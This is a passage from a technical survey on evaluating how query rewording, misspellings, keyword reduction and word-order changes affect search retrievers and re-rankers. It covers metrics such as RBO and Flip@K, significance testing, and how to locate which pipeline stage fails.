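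The word "drop" is ambiguous in the literature. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis et al., 2026) defines its drop rate as a relative drop, while *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (Abdallah, Holdcroft et al., 2026) measures robustness as a drop in nDCG@10. The second paper uses BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, on which BM25 averages 14.5 out of 100 and the best retriever averages 29.4. A five-point loss would be about a third of BM25's score but about a sixth of the best retriever's.

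The average relative drop is also ambiguous, because it depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after computing the percentage. Suppose that one query's score falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and another's from 0.1 to 0. The average score falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a relative drop of 20%. But the individual drops are 11% and 100%, which average 56%. Averaging the individual percentages gives great weight to queries that scored badly to begin with, and is impossible if any original score was 0, since its percentage is undefined. It is safer to average the scores first.

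### How much the results change

Jaccard overlap is the simplest measure of change. For result sets A and B, it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard overlap falls faster than one might expect as two result lists diverge. If two top-ten lists share eight documents, they contain twelve distinct documents between them, so the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. With five shared documents it is 0.33. Jaccard overlap also ignores order, so two lists with the same ten documents score 1 even if one is the reverse of the other.

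Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced in 2010, takes order into account. It compares the two lists at every depth d, from the first result downwards, and gives the upper depths more weight:

RBO(A, B) = (1 − φ) × Σ φ^(d−1) × |A₁..d ∩ B₁..d| / d, for d = 1, 2, 3 and so on

A₁..d is the first d results in A. The constant φ, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a reader who has looked at one result goes on to the next, so a reader looks at 1 / (1 − φ) results on average, or ten when φ = 0.9. With that φ, if two long lists differ only in that their first and second results are swapped, they have no overlap at depth 1 and full overlap at every greater depth, and RBO is 0.90. Swapping the ninth and tenth results instead gives an RBO of 0.995. The Jaccard overlap of the top ten is 1 in both cases.

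RBO needs long result lists. With φ = 0.9, depths beyond ten carry 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the weight, so a tester who has saved only ten results per query must choose a smaller φ or accept a wide range of possible scores. Bailey and colleagues had 200 results per query, which left almost no uncertainty in the score.

Some tests have a single right answer per query, such as one product. Liang and colleagues measure change in such a test with Flip@K. A query is a hit if the target is among the first K results, and a pair of wordings flips if one is a hit and the other a miss:

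Flip@K = pairs with exactly one hit / pairs with at least one hit

The same study defines Deg@K as the hit rate of the original queries minus the hit rate of the variations. In this invented example, K is 10, and each of 100 information needs has an original query and one variation.

| | Variation hits | Variation misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hits | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Original misses | 13 | 27 | 40 |
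| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Of the 73 pairs with any hit, 28 have flipped, so Flip@10 is 38%. Switching to the second wording would make 15 people miss their product and let 13 others find theirs. These losses and gains nearly cancel out in the average, so the hit rate falls only from 60% to 58%. Deg@10 is therefore 2 points, which makes the system look almost unaffected.

Flip@K is one minus the Jaccard overlap between the information needs that the first wording satisfies and those that the second satisfies. It leaves out the 27 pairs in which both wordings failed. Two retrievers' scores are therefore calculated from different pairs, and the score of a retriever that seldom finds anything is based on few pairs, so Flip@K is best reported with the hit rate.

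The target can also drop in the ranking and still count as a hit. To measure this, Liang and colleagues take the target's reciprocal rank under each wording (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 0 if it is missing). They then calculate |RR₁ − RR₂| / √2, which is the standard deviation of the two values, and average it over all pairs. A fall from first to second place gives 0.35, and a fall from eleventh to twelfth gives 0.005. The plain difference in mean reciprocal rank keeps the sign of each change, so gains and losses cancel, as they do in Deg@K.

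### Many wordings for one need

A collection such as UQV100 gives a tester dozens of scores for each information need, one for each wording. In *Query Variations and their Effect on Comparing Information Retrieval Systems*, Zuccon, Palotti and Hanbury (2016) proposed judging systems by the variance of those scores as well as their mean. The scores vary because some needs are harder than others and because some wordings of the same need work better than others.

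| | Need 1, three wordings | Need 2, three wordings | Mean | Variance between needs | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0 |
| System B | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.06 |

The means are equal, but system B's results depend entirely on how people phrase the request. Other things being equal, the steadier system is better under the mean-variance view. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean gives a single score, though the choice of multiple is subjective. An unusually good wording raises the variance as much as an unusually bad one, so it also counts against the system. A system that fails on everything has a variance of 0, so variance is meaningful only alongside the mean.

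Bailey and colleagues measure stability without using relevance. Their retrieval consistency measure first merges a system's rankings for all wordings of an information need into one reference ranking, the centroid. A document gets (1 − φ) × φ^(i−1) points for each ranking that places it at rank i, and the centroid orders documents by total points. In the paper's example of four rankings, document A comes first twice, fourth once and is missing once, while document D comes second three times and third once. With φ = 0.6, A ranks above D, with 0.89 points to 0.86. Raising φ to 0.9 gives lower ranks more weight and puts D ahead, with 0.35 points to 0.27.

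The consistency of a need is then the average RBO between each wording's ranking and the centroid, and the consistency of a system is the average over needs. Across UQV100, the five systems scored between 0.32 and 0.44, far below the ideal of 1. Needs with more wordings tended to have lower consistency, but the correlation was weak (−0.35 to −0.43). A system's consistency could also vary widely from one need to another.

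The great advantage of this measure is that it requires no relevance judgements. It has three weaknesses. A system that returned the same useless page for every query would score 1. Each ranking is compared with a centroid that includes it, so an information need with only two or three wordings will look more consistent than it is. And each distinct wording counts once, however many people typed it, so the score reflects the range of wordings rather than the typical searcher's experience.

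How much of the variation in scores comes from wording? Culpepper, Faggioli and colleagues (2021), in *Topic Difficulty*, ran 288 configurations of a word-matching search engine on 25 topics that three news collections share. They sampled 18 wordings per topic, some written by people and some taken from a Bing log, and used analysis of variance, which splits the total squared deviation from the mean score into parts. The published sums of squares give these shares:

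| Source of variation | Robust 2004 | CORE 2017 | CORE 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 45% | 54% | 51% |
| Wording within a topic | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| System | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Topics that suit particular systems | 8% | 7% | 12% |
| Remainder | 13% | 11% | 13% |

Wording mattered at least seven times as much as the choice of system. The gap is partly due to the systems tested, which were all variants of one engine and included no neural models. The choice of system would presumably matter more in a comparison between a BM25 pipeline and a modern re-ranker.

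The wording share measures how much better or worse some wordings are for all 288 systems on average, though it is also easy to misread as a measure of fragility. A query that leaves out the essential word, for example, will do badly everywhere. Whether one system is more robust than another depends on how each reacts to particular wordings, and those differences fall into the remaining 11% to 13%, together with noise.

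When a test compares an original query with its variants, some of the loss may arise because the original was a better query than most. Official title queries were often among the best wordings of their topics, though one was the best of all on one news collection and among the worst on another. Bailey and colleagues found that for one of their systems the most popular wording of each need averaged an nDCG of 0.409, against 0.336 for all wordings. A tester who took the popular wording as the original would report a relative drop of 18%.

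### The worst and the best of several wordings

The worst-of-n score is the lowest score among n wordings of a need, averaged over needs, and the best-of-n score is the highest. A published example shows how strongly both depend on n. Alaofi and colleagues give scores for seven wordings of "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea". With ANCE, a dense retriever, they are 0.35 for the original and 0.51, 0.10, 0.13, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.47 for the rewrites. If a tester had drawn only n of the seven at random, the expected results would have been:

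| n | Worst of n | Best of n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The retriever is the same in every row. More generally, if a share f of all wordings fails completely, the chance that n independent wordings include a failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 5%, this chance is 23% for five wordings and 92% for fifty, so two systems can be compared only at the same n. When needs have different numbers of valid variations, the fair method is to draw equal-sized random subsets from each and average the results.

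The best-of-n score shows how much a perfect choice of wording could improve results. For the Bailey system, the best wording of each need averaged 0.503, compared with 0.409 for the most popular wording. Penha and colleagues found gains of 0.08 and 0.06 over the original queries on their two test sets. These are upper limits, because only someone who already has the relevance judgements can tell which wording is best.

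### One word in six, one word in eighteen

The same edit affects a short query more than a long one. One changed word is 17% of a six-word query but less than 6% of an eighteen-word one. In BM25, a misspelling that matches nothing would reduce a document's score by those same percentages if all the words carried equal weight. A dense retriever doesn't add up scores for individual words, but a longer query still gives it more undamaged text to infer the meaning from.

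Li and colleagues offer query length as a partial explanation of their results for paraphrases. MS MARCO queries average 6.0 words, and paraphrasing them lowered the retrievers' scores by 13% to 20%. Questions in HotpotQA, a set that requires facts from more than one article, average 17.6 words, and scores fell by about 3%. Natural Questions averages 9.2 words, and the drop was in between. The explanation is plausible but untested, since the data sets differ in many ways besides length.

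Comparisons between data sets should use relative drops. Penha and colleagues report that misspellings lowered scores by 0.25 points on the TREC queries (5.5 words on average) and 0.08 on ANTIQUE (10.5 words), and suggest query length as the reason. But scores on ANTIQUE were already much lower without misspellings. For monoT5 with swapped letters, the score fell by 0.2047 on TREC and 0.0824 on ANTIQUE, but the relative drops were 29% and 25%, so most of the apparent gap disappears. To isolate the effect of length, a tester can group one collection's queries by length or scale the number of edits to the number of words.

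### Separating a real loss from noise

Some queries are much harder than others, so a test of significance should compare each variation with its own original. The paired t-test takes the difference d for each of N queries and computes

t = mean(d) / (standard deviation of d / √N)

A large t means that a loss of this size would rarely arise by chance. Whether a loss is significant depends partly on N. When Penha and colleagues swapped two words in each query, their BERT re-ranker's loss of 0.010 on the 43 TREC queries was not significant, but its smaller loss of 0.008 on the 200 ANTIQUE queries was. Finding no significant loss on 43 queries is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A confidence interval is more informative because it shows how large the loss could plausibly be.

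Testing seven ranking models with ten generators takes 70 tests per collection. At the usual 5% level, about 3.5 of them would come out significant by chance even if nothing had changed. Penha and colleagues found 49 significant losses on TREC and 54 on ANTIQUE, which is far too many for chance, so the general finding holds, but a single borderline result could still be a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 70, or about 0.0007.

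Random choices in the query generator also affect the results. A rule that misspells a random word may change an important word in one run and an unimportant one in the next. Li and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) and published the mean and standard deviation. Repeating the tests shows how much the results depend on the generator, but it adds no new information needs. Running 43 queries with five seeds each doesn't give 215 independent queries, so the tester should average each query's scores over the seeds before running the t-test.

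Ungraded documents also cause apparent losses. *Pooled Evaluation Over Query Variations* reports that differences between users' queries enlarge the pool of documents to judge just as much as differences between systems do. It concludes that collection builders must include the variations early because they cannot deal with them effectively later. Moffat (2016), in *Judgment Pool Effects Caused by Query Variations*, found the same on UQV100 with five systems. Penha and colleagues found slightly more graded documents in the top ten for the variations than for the original queries (4.3% more on TREC and 0.4% more on ANTIQUE), which rules out missing grades as the cause of their losses.

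A reader can also correct their averages for the original queries that stand in for invalid variations. If V of N variations are valid,

loss on valid variations = published loss × N / V

The WordNet synonyms on TREC gave valid variations for only 16 of the 43 queries, so a published average loss of 0.05 across all 43 would mean an average loss of 0.13 on the queries that changed. This correction gives the absolute loss. Calculating the relative loss also requires the original scores of those 16 queries, which may not be typical of the 43.

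The averaging method affects even the paper's main figure. The 70 relative drops calculated from the published TREC averages have a mean of about 23%. The paper reports 20.6% for valid variations only, although leaving out the unchanged queries should have raised the figure. The researchers may have averaged the percentage changes for individual queries, in which case a large gain from a low starting score can offset many losses. Their 20% is best read as a rough estimate of the drop.

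All these measures assume that the same query always returns the same results. A retriever with a fixed index and exact search comes close. Abdallah and colleagues reproduced published BRIGHT scores to within half a point out of 100 on nearly every task, and put the exceptions down to small numerical differences between runs. A system that includes a language model, or searches a live index, may answer differently each time. It needs a rerun baseline, which is the amount of change between repeated runs of an identical query:

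change due to wording = change between wordings − change between reruns

Suppose the sources an assistant cites have a Jaccard overlap of 0.80 between two runs of the same wording and 0.55 between two different wordings. The sources change by 0.20 without any rewording and by 0.45 with it, so the new wording accounts for about 0.25. The tester should run every wording several times and alternate between them, so that a system update partway through doesn't affect only one wording.

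## Finding which stage of the pipeline fails

A loss at the end of a pipeline may come from the first-stage retriever, the re-ranker or both. Two queries from the 2019 TREC test set illustrate the difference. In "what is theraderm used for", a typo in the product's name reduced a BERT re-ranker's score to zero. Without that name, BM25 could match little besides "used", so the right passages probably never reached BERT. When Penha and colleagues changed "right pelvic pain causes" to "causes pelvic pain right", the score fell by 46%. BM25 ignores word order, so it returned the same candidates both times, and the entire loss came from BERT.

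To repair a pipeline, a tester has to find which stage fails, since improving the wrong one doesn't help. For example, a better re-ranker would not have found the missing theraderm passages, and the pelvic pain example needed more than a better first stage. The Penha study (2021, final version 2022) was the first to try to locate such failures for ordinary query variations. Its models are now old, but its checks work on any two-stage pipeline.

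### Seven rankers and four kinds of change

The study compared seven rankers on 43 TREC queries and 200 ANTIQUE queries. BM25 and RM3 match words. RM3 runs the query, adds words from the top results and searches again. KNRM compares the vectors of single query words with those of document words, and cKNRM does the same for short runs of neighbouring words. EPIC, BERT and T5 are transformers, the type of neural network used in today's language models. All five neural models re-ranked BM25's top 100 results.

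On the variations that passed the annotators' check, the seven rankers lost an average of 20.62% on TREC and 19.21% on ANTIQUE. Each score below is the average of the published nDCG@10 figures for the generators in one category, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Queries | BM25, TREC | BERT, TREC | T5, TREC | BM25, ANTIQUE | BERT, ANTIQUE | T5, ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.480 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.229 | 0.421 | 0.334 |
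| Misspelled | 0.250 (47.9%) | 0.377 (41.5%) | 0.446 (36.3%) | 0.160 (30.1%) | 0.288 (31.5%) | 0.255 (23.5%) |
| Reduced to keywords | 0.450 (6.2%) | 0.588 (8.9%) | 0.629 (10.1%) | 0.197 (13.8%) | 0.326 (22.5%) | 0.280 (16.2%) |
| Two words swapped | 0.480 (0%) | 0.635 (1.6%) | 0.697 (0.4%) | 0.229 (0%) | 0.413 (1.9%) | 0.325 (2.7%) |
| Paraphrased | 0.393 (18.1%) | 0.526 (18.4%) | 0.604 (13.7%) | 0.184 (19.4%) | 0.337 (20.1%) | 0.284 (14.9%) |

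Misspellings did by far the most damage to every ranker. T5 held up better than BERT against misspellings and paraphrases on both collections, even though the researchers trained BERT on each collection and used a T5 model already trained on MS MARCO without training it further.

The rows for keywords and paraphrases are less certain than the other two. Penha and colleagues give an average loss of 0.03 for paraphrases on ANTIQUE, but their table averages 0.05 across the seven rankers. Replacing invalid variations with the original queries should have made the table's losses smaller, not larger, so the table may include some variations that the annotators rejected. This would hardly affect the rows for misspellings and word swaps, because nearly all of those variations counted as valid.

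One stage can depend on another. RM3, for example, adds words from the first results to the query, so it doesn't help when those results are wrong. With the original TREC queries, RM3 raised the score from BM25's 0.480 to 0.516. With two letters swapped, both rankers scored 0.275.

### Searching deeper

A variation may push relevant documents down the first-stage list without removing them. You can test for this by re-ranking the top 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates for both the original query and the variation. If the loss disappears as the list grows, the retriever was finding the documents but ranking them too low, and a longer candidate list will solve the problem.

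In the Penha study it did not disappear. For misspelled queries, BM25's top 10 held 6% of the relevant documents, its top 100 held 25% and its top 1,000 held 48%. As the candidate list grew, BERT's average loss shrank only from 40% to 34% and then to 31%. (These losses are larger than the 22% that the published TREC averages imply for BERT with 100 candidates, so the researchers probably averaged them differently or over other queries. The trend is more informative than the levels.)

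This rules out a short candidate list as the main cause. Penha and colleagues also conclude that re-rankers fail even when they receive more relevant documents. The depth check alone cannot establish that, because BM25 still missed more than half of the relevant documents at 1,000 candidates. How much this matters depends on how many relevant documents a topic has. Losing one of two is serious, but if there are fifty, finding 24 is enough to fill the top ten, although the best ones may be missing.

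A tester can find which stage fails by calculating a ceiling for each list of candidates, which is the best nDCG@10 that any re-ranker could reach with them. To get it, the tester sorts the candidates by the assessors' grades and computes nDCG@10 for that order, keeping the ideal DCG of the whole collection as the divisor. The re-ranker is at fault if the actual score falls while the ceiling stays near 1, and the first stage is at fault if the ceiling falls as far as the score.

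Some systems come closer to passing the depth check. *Out of Style* (2025), a study of how RAG systems handle differences in linguistic style, applied the check to two dense retrievers, Contriever and ModernBERT. The recall gap between original and rewritten queries narrowed as the systems fetched more documents, but it did not close. Adding a re-ranker recovered part of the loss in the top five. The researchers infer that rewriting a query mainly moves the right documents lower in the list, a milder failure than losing them.

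Deeper lists can also make results worse. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, found that re-rankers improve at first as they score more documents, then gradually get worse, and beyond some depth can lower the quality of the results. A poor score at 1,000 candidates may therefore have nothing to do with the wording, so the original query has to be tested at the same depths. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) notes that the best depth also varies from query to query, so a single large setting could favour one wording over the other.

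### Giving each stage a different query

A more direct check is to send the original query to the first stage and the variation to the re-ranker. The candidates are then the same as for the original query, so any remaining loss must come from the re-ranker. Penha and colleagues found that the average loss fell from about 20% to about 9%, but significant losses remained.

This rules out the first stage as the only cause, and the researchers are right to emphasise that neural re-rankers are fragile too. But 11 of the 20 percentage points disappeared once BM25 received the original query, so more than half of the average loss depended on the first stage. Taking the 20% as a measure of how badly BERT-like models handle rewording would overestimate their weakness by a factor of about two.

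The exact split also depends on which stage the tester repairs first. A complete version of the check needs a fourth run, with the variation in the first stage and the original query in the re-ranker. These scores are invented but give losses close to the published ones:

| First stage receives | Re-ranker receives original | Re-ranker receives variation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.64 |
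| Variation | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The full loss is 0.70 − 0.56 = 0.14. Changing only the re-ranker's query lowers the score by 0.06, and changing only the first stage's query lowers it by 0.10. These add up to 0.16, more than the full loss, because the effects overlap when the re-ranker would have misranked a document that never reaches it. The first stage is responsible for between 0.08 (0.14 − 0.06) and 0.10 of the loss, or 57% to 71%. Penha and colleagues report three of the four runs, so their 11 points are one of two possible estimates of the first stage's share, and the other could be higher or lower.

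An earlier study used the same method and found a different split. *Multi-Stage Conversational Passage Retrieval* (2020) deals with follow-up questions such as "What are their adaptations?", which make sense only in a conversation (about sharks, in this case). The researchers compared several ways of turning such questions into complete queries, with queries rewritten by people as the standard. They first used each rewrite in both stages. Then they fixed the candidates at the top 1,000 BM25 results for the human version and changed only what BERT received. The scores are nDCG@3, which covers the top three results:

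| Query | Used in both stages | Used by BERT only |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by a person | 0.579 | 0.579 |
| Rewritten as a question by T5 | 0.556 | 0.566 |
| Keywords from earlier turns added | 0.481 | 0.518 |
| Follow-up question unchanged | 0.266 | 0.295 |

With added keywords, 0.061 of the 0.098 loss remained after the researchers fixed the candidates, so BERT accounted for most of it. With the unchanged follow-up questions, 91% of the loss remained. This is unsurprising because a model that reads only "What are their adaptations?" can't identify which animal the user means, even if the candidates include the right passages. An unchanged follow-up also isn't a valid variation by Penha's definition, because it leaves out part of the request. The longer candidate list probably helped the first stage too. The comparison still shows that each stage's share of the loss depends on the kind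 of change as well as on the models.

When each query has only one known relevant passage, as most MS MARCO queries do, recall alone roughly separates the retriever's failures from the re-ranker's. In *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) misspelled one word in each of 6,980 such queries and ran them through a dense retriever followed by a BERT re-ranker. The share of relevant passages that the retriever placed in its top 1,000 fell from 94.0% to 71.2%. The re-ranker's mean reciprocal rank fell by 34%, from 0.379 to 0.250.

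A passage outside the top 1,000 adds nothing to the re-ranker's score. If the queries that lost their passage were typical, this alone would lower the score by 24%, and the score on the remaining queries would need to fall by only about 13% to produce the full drop. By this estimate, the first stage again causes most of the drop. Its true share is probably smaller, because the system likely ranked the lost passages badly even with correct spelling.

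Zhuang and Zuccon had avoided BM25 as a first stage because they expected typos to make it miss relevant passages. But its recall on the misspelled queries was 69.6%, only slightly below the dense retriever's 71.2%. Replacing a word-matching first stage with an early dense retriever would therefore have kept few more relevant passages in the candidate list.

### Counting the graded documents

Neither of these checks can detect when a score drops only because some retrieved documents have no grades. To rule out this cause, a tester counts the graded documents in each ranker's top ten for the original query and for the variation. The count rose slightly on both collections for the Penha pipelines, so they passed this check.

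An average count can hide a problem with one generator, so a tester should count separately for each. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the ungraded documents. Two lists may each contain three ungraded documents, all useless in one list and all relevant in the other. Reading the ungraded results by hand where the losses are largest takes little time and shows whether they are relevant.

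### Which rankers fail on the same queries

Penha and colleagues recorded how much each ANTIQUE query's score changed and correlated the changes between rankers to see whether different models have trouble with the same queries. A correlation of 1 means that two rankers' score changes rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| Pair of rankers | Misspelling | Keywords | Paraphrase | Word order |
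|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and RM3 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| KNRM and cKNRM | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| BERT and T5 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| BM25 and BERT | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| BM25 and T5 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Models of the same type tend to fail together. For misspellings, the score changes of BERT and T5 have a correlation of 0.80, so a linear relation accounts for 64% of their variation (0.80 squared), compared with 23% for BM25 and BERT. A second transformer is therefore a poor safeguard against the failures of the first. The perfect correlation between BM25 and RM3 for word order is not evidence of shared failures, because swapping words left both rankers' scores practically unchanged.

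The researchers interpret these patterns as evidence that each type of model makes its own kind of mistake. That may be true, but the five neural models also share a source of failure, since they all re-rank the same 100 BM25 results. When BM25 leaves the relevant documents out of those results, BERT and T5 both fail, however differently they work. BM25's own score reflects only its top ten results, so it can stay the same when relevant documents further down the list drop out, even though this affects every re-ranker. Recalculating the correlations with the candidates fixed would show how much the re-rankers' own mistakes have in common.

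### Word order and missing question words

Changing the word order had almost no effect on the averages, partly because BM25, RM3 and KNRM ignore it. cKNRM had the largest relative drops, 4.5% on TREC and 4.2% on ANTIQUE, which makes sense because it compares runs of neighbouring words, and swapping words breaks up some of those runs.

The small effect on transformers is more surprising, since they do receive the order of the words. Penha and colleagues point to research on other language tasks in which transformers also relied on word order less than people had assumed. The subject of a search is also often clear from the words alone. Someone who types "treatment carotid cavernous fistula" almost certainly means treatment for that condition. Some queries can still be harmed even though the average effect is small, as the pelvic pain example shows. BERT's and T5's changes correlate at only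 0.16 here, so a tester can infer little about one model from a swap that harms the other.

Turning questions into keywords affected the transformers more than BM25. In the paper, the word-matching models lost 0.03 on TREC and 0.01 on ANTIQUE, while the transformers lost 0.05 and 0.04. Stopword removal gives the clearest comparison because it deletes only very common words. On ANTIQUE, BM25's score fell by 0.7%, T5's by 4.1% and BERT's by 9.1%. BM25 gives common words little weight, so removing them has little effect on its results. A transformer can use words such as "how" and "why" to work out what kind of answer the searcher wants.

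Another likely reason is that BERT re-rankers are trained on full questions. *Multi-Stage Conversational Passage Retrieval* suggests that they therefore work best with queries that read like natural language. In that study, BM25 found nearly as many relevant passages with the added keywords as with T5's rewritten questions (73.0% against 74.4% in the top 1,000). But when BERT ranked identical candidates, it scored 0.518 with the keywords and 0.566 with the questions. The keyword queries also contained leftovers from earlier turns, such as "tiger sharks" in a question about mako sharks, so their form may not be the only cause of the lower score.

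The preference for questions is small and has exceptions. EPIC, also a transformer, scored slightly higher on ANTIQUE without stopwords. For BERT, shortening "who is robert gray" to "robert gray" raised the score by 0.34. On TREC, removing stopwords made no significant difference to any ranker.

### How far the split applies to other pipelines

The split between 11 and 9 points is an average over all kinds of variation, and it must differ greatly from one kind to another. With BM25 as the first stage, swapping the order of words in a query doesn't change the candidates, so any loss comes from the re-ranker. The re-ranker's share of the loss may be close to zero for a misspelled product name. A tester who copies the method should therefore report the split separately for each generator.

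The query sets are also small, particularly TREC's with 43 queries, and each generator produced only one variation per query. The finding that both stages lose quality is more reliable than the exact proportions, for which the study gives no margin of error.

The largest limitation is that every pipeline started with BM25. *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026) replaced BM25 with E5, a newer dense retriever, on the same 2019 TREC test set. nDCG@10 before re-ranking rose by 20 points out of 100, and re-ranking then added much less than it had with BM25's candidates. That experiment used only the original queries, so it doesn't show how rewording affects E5. But when the first stage already puts most of the good documents near the top, a re-ranker has less to correct, and one that handles a new wording badly can undo a good order. The BERT-era proportions may not hold for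 such a pipeline, so anyone running one would have to measure them again with the same four runs.

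## How current retrievers and re-rankers cope

The BERT and T5 re-rankers that Penha and colleagues tested are now old, and many systems start with a dense retriever instead of BM25. In *Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models*, Hagen, Scells and Potthast (2024) repeated the study with five newer embedding models, used as dense retrievers, and found the same weakness, though less severe.

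The five models range in size from SBERT, with 66 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to E5-Mistral, with seven billion. The other three were AnglE, Ada v2 (a commercial model from OpenAI, which has not published its design) and a version of CharacterBERT designed and trained to cope with typos. When the experiments began, E5-Mistral and AnglE held the top two places on MTEB, a leaderboard for embedding models. The researchers reused the variations that had passed the human check in the Penha study, so changes in meaning should account for little of the loss.

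Changing the wording sometimes raised the five embedding models' scores but mostly lowered them, and only the drops were statistically significant. None of the models was robust. Misspellings had hurt the older pipelines most on both test sets, but on ANTIQUE all five embedding models did worst on questions reduced to keywords. This weakness matters because, according to Hagen and colleagues, about 70% of information-seeking queries are keyword queries, while 26% contain typos.

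They also measured how far each variation moved the query's vector. Raw cosine similarities are not comparable between models. Two unrelated texts have an average similarity of 0.71 in CharacterBERT, for example, so a score of 0.75 there means almost nothing. The researchers corrected for this with

adjusted similarity = (cos − μ) / (1 − μ)

where μ is the model's average similarity for unrelated texts. A raw score of 0.90 in CharacterBERT becomes 0.66. By this measure CharacterBERT's vectors moved least when a query was misspelled, and AnglE's moved least under every other kind of change. Yet neither model's rankings were robust, so a fairly stable vector is no guarantee of a stable ranking.

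### Misspellings separate the models

Hagen and colleagues had only 243 original queries, while Li and colleagues used 18,485 from MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the finance question set FiQA. Li and colleagues tested eight dense retrievers, the newest from October 2025, but left BM25 and re-rankers out of this part of their study.

Contriever (2022) and BGE-M3 (2024) are BERT-style encoders with 110 million and 561 million parameters, respectively. The other six use large language models with four to eight billion parameters, and their input includes a short description of the task before each query. Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose retrievers. ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed had extra training for queries that require reasoning, such as a maths problem whose solution depends on a theorem that isn't named in the query.

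For the misspellings, a program picked one word of more than three letters in each query and inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters in it. Multiplying the original MS MARCO scores (nDCG@10) by the share that each retriever kept gives the approximate scores on misspelled queries, here out of 100:

| Retriever | Original score | Relative drop | Score with one typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 40.7 | about 42% | 24 |
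| BGE-M3 | 38.4 | about 17% | 32 |
| Qwen3, Linq and GTE | 43.7 to 46.0 | 6–12% | 38 to 43 |
| DIVER | 31.4 | about 27% | 23 |
| ReasonEmbed | 32.3 | about 27% | 24 |

With one typo per query, the three general-purpose retrievers score about as well as Contriever does on correctly spelled queries. That is progress on the kind of variation that did the most harm in the Penha experiments. Contriever itself falls to 24 with a typo, barely above the 21.8 that BM25 gets on the original queries. An ordinary benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a retriever handles typos, since Contriever and BGE-M3 are only two points apart on correctly spelled queries.

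The reasoning-trained retrievers did not show the same gain. (Li and colleagues give no separate MS MARCO figure for ReasonIR.) Part of the 27% is due to low starting scores, which make any loss a larger percentage, but DIVER and ReasonEmbed also lost more in absolute terms, dropping between eight and nine points compared with about three to six for the general-purpose models.

Within one family of models, larger retrievers are more robust. On Natural Questions, the smallest Qwen3 retriever, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 17.4% to misspellings, while the largest, with eight billion, lost 10.1%. Larger Qwen3 models also coped better with synonyms and missing stopwords, but the benefit for paraphrases and word order was weaker and depended on the data set. Size is a poor guide to robustness across families. ReasonEmbed uses an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model, yet it lost at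 least twice as much on MS MARCO as the Qwen3 retriever of the same size. Further training for another purpose can apparently undo Qwen3's resistance to typos.

The differences between models were smaller on Natural Questions, where Contriever lost about 24%. On FiQA they were smaller still, and the results varied more between seeds. FiQA has only 648 test queries, so it is weak evidence of which of two retrievers is more robust.

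### Synonyms, paraphrases and word order

Replacing one word in each MS MARCO query with a synonym lowered the eight retrievers' scores by 22% to 27%, with little difference between the small encoders and the large language models. For Qwen3, Linq and GTE, the drop was at least 1.8 times as large as the drop from a typo. Paraphrasing the whole query did less harm than replacing one word, lowering scores by 13% to 20%.

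Many of the synonyms were probably poor, which would make that result less strange. Li and colleagues took each replacement from either a word embedding or WordNet, the same two methods that produced "blackness energy" in the Penha study, and they describe no human check of the output. One of their examples turns "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". In the Penha study, these two methods produced 86 variations of the TREC queries, which come from MS MARCO, and half of them passed the annotators' check.

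Suppose half the swaps in the newer test also changed the meaning or failed in some other way. If the bad swaps caused a 40% loss and the good ones a 10% loss, the measured loss would be 25%, the middle of the published range. These two percentages are invented, but they show that the data are compatible with a true loss well below 22%. Bad swaps would also help explain why the eight models had such similar losses. When a swap changes a query's meaning, a better retriever cannot recover the old answer.

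The paraphrases, which came from back-translation and a T5 model trained on Quora questions, also had faults. For example, "Why does king from tekken wear a mask" became "Why the King of Tekken Wears a Mask", which turns the name of a character in the video game *Tekken* into a title. Paraphrases identical to the original query may also have lowered the average loss. These numbers are therefore weak evidence that rephrasing a whole query does less harm than changing a single word.

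The Li study also gives indirect evidence on how retrievers handle rewording by people. One of its 30 data sets contains 10,000 questions from Quora, and the retriever has to find other users' versions of the same question. The three general-purpose models and BGE-M3 scored about 89 or 90 out of 100, DIVER 88, Contriever 86 and ReasonIR 81. BM25 reached 77, so many of these duplicates share their main words. ReasonEmbed scored only 48.5, although it was the best on BRIGHT, the reasoning benchmark. These results show that most current retrievers place human paraphrases close together and that a specialised one may not, but the task doesn't measure whether two wordings return the same results.

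Some dense retrievers are more sensitive to word order than the older pipelines, in which BM25 ignored it when choosing candidates. When words were swapped in Natural Questions queries, Contriever lost about 3% and several of the larger models lost more, although GTE's loss was close to that of the small encoders. The pattern was weaker on MS MARCO and HotpotQA. Some swaps damage the query itself. For example, "who plays the doc in back to the future" becomes "who back the doc in plays to the future", which breaks up the film's title.

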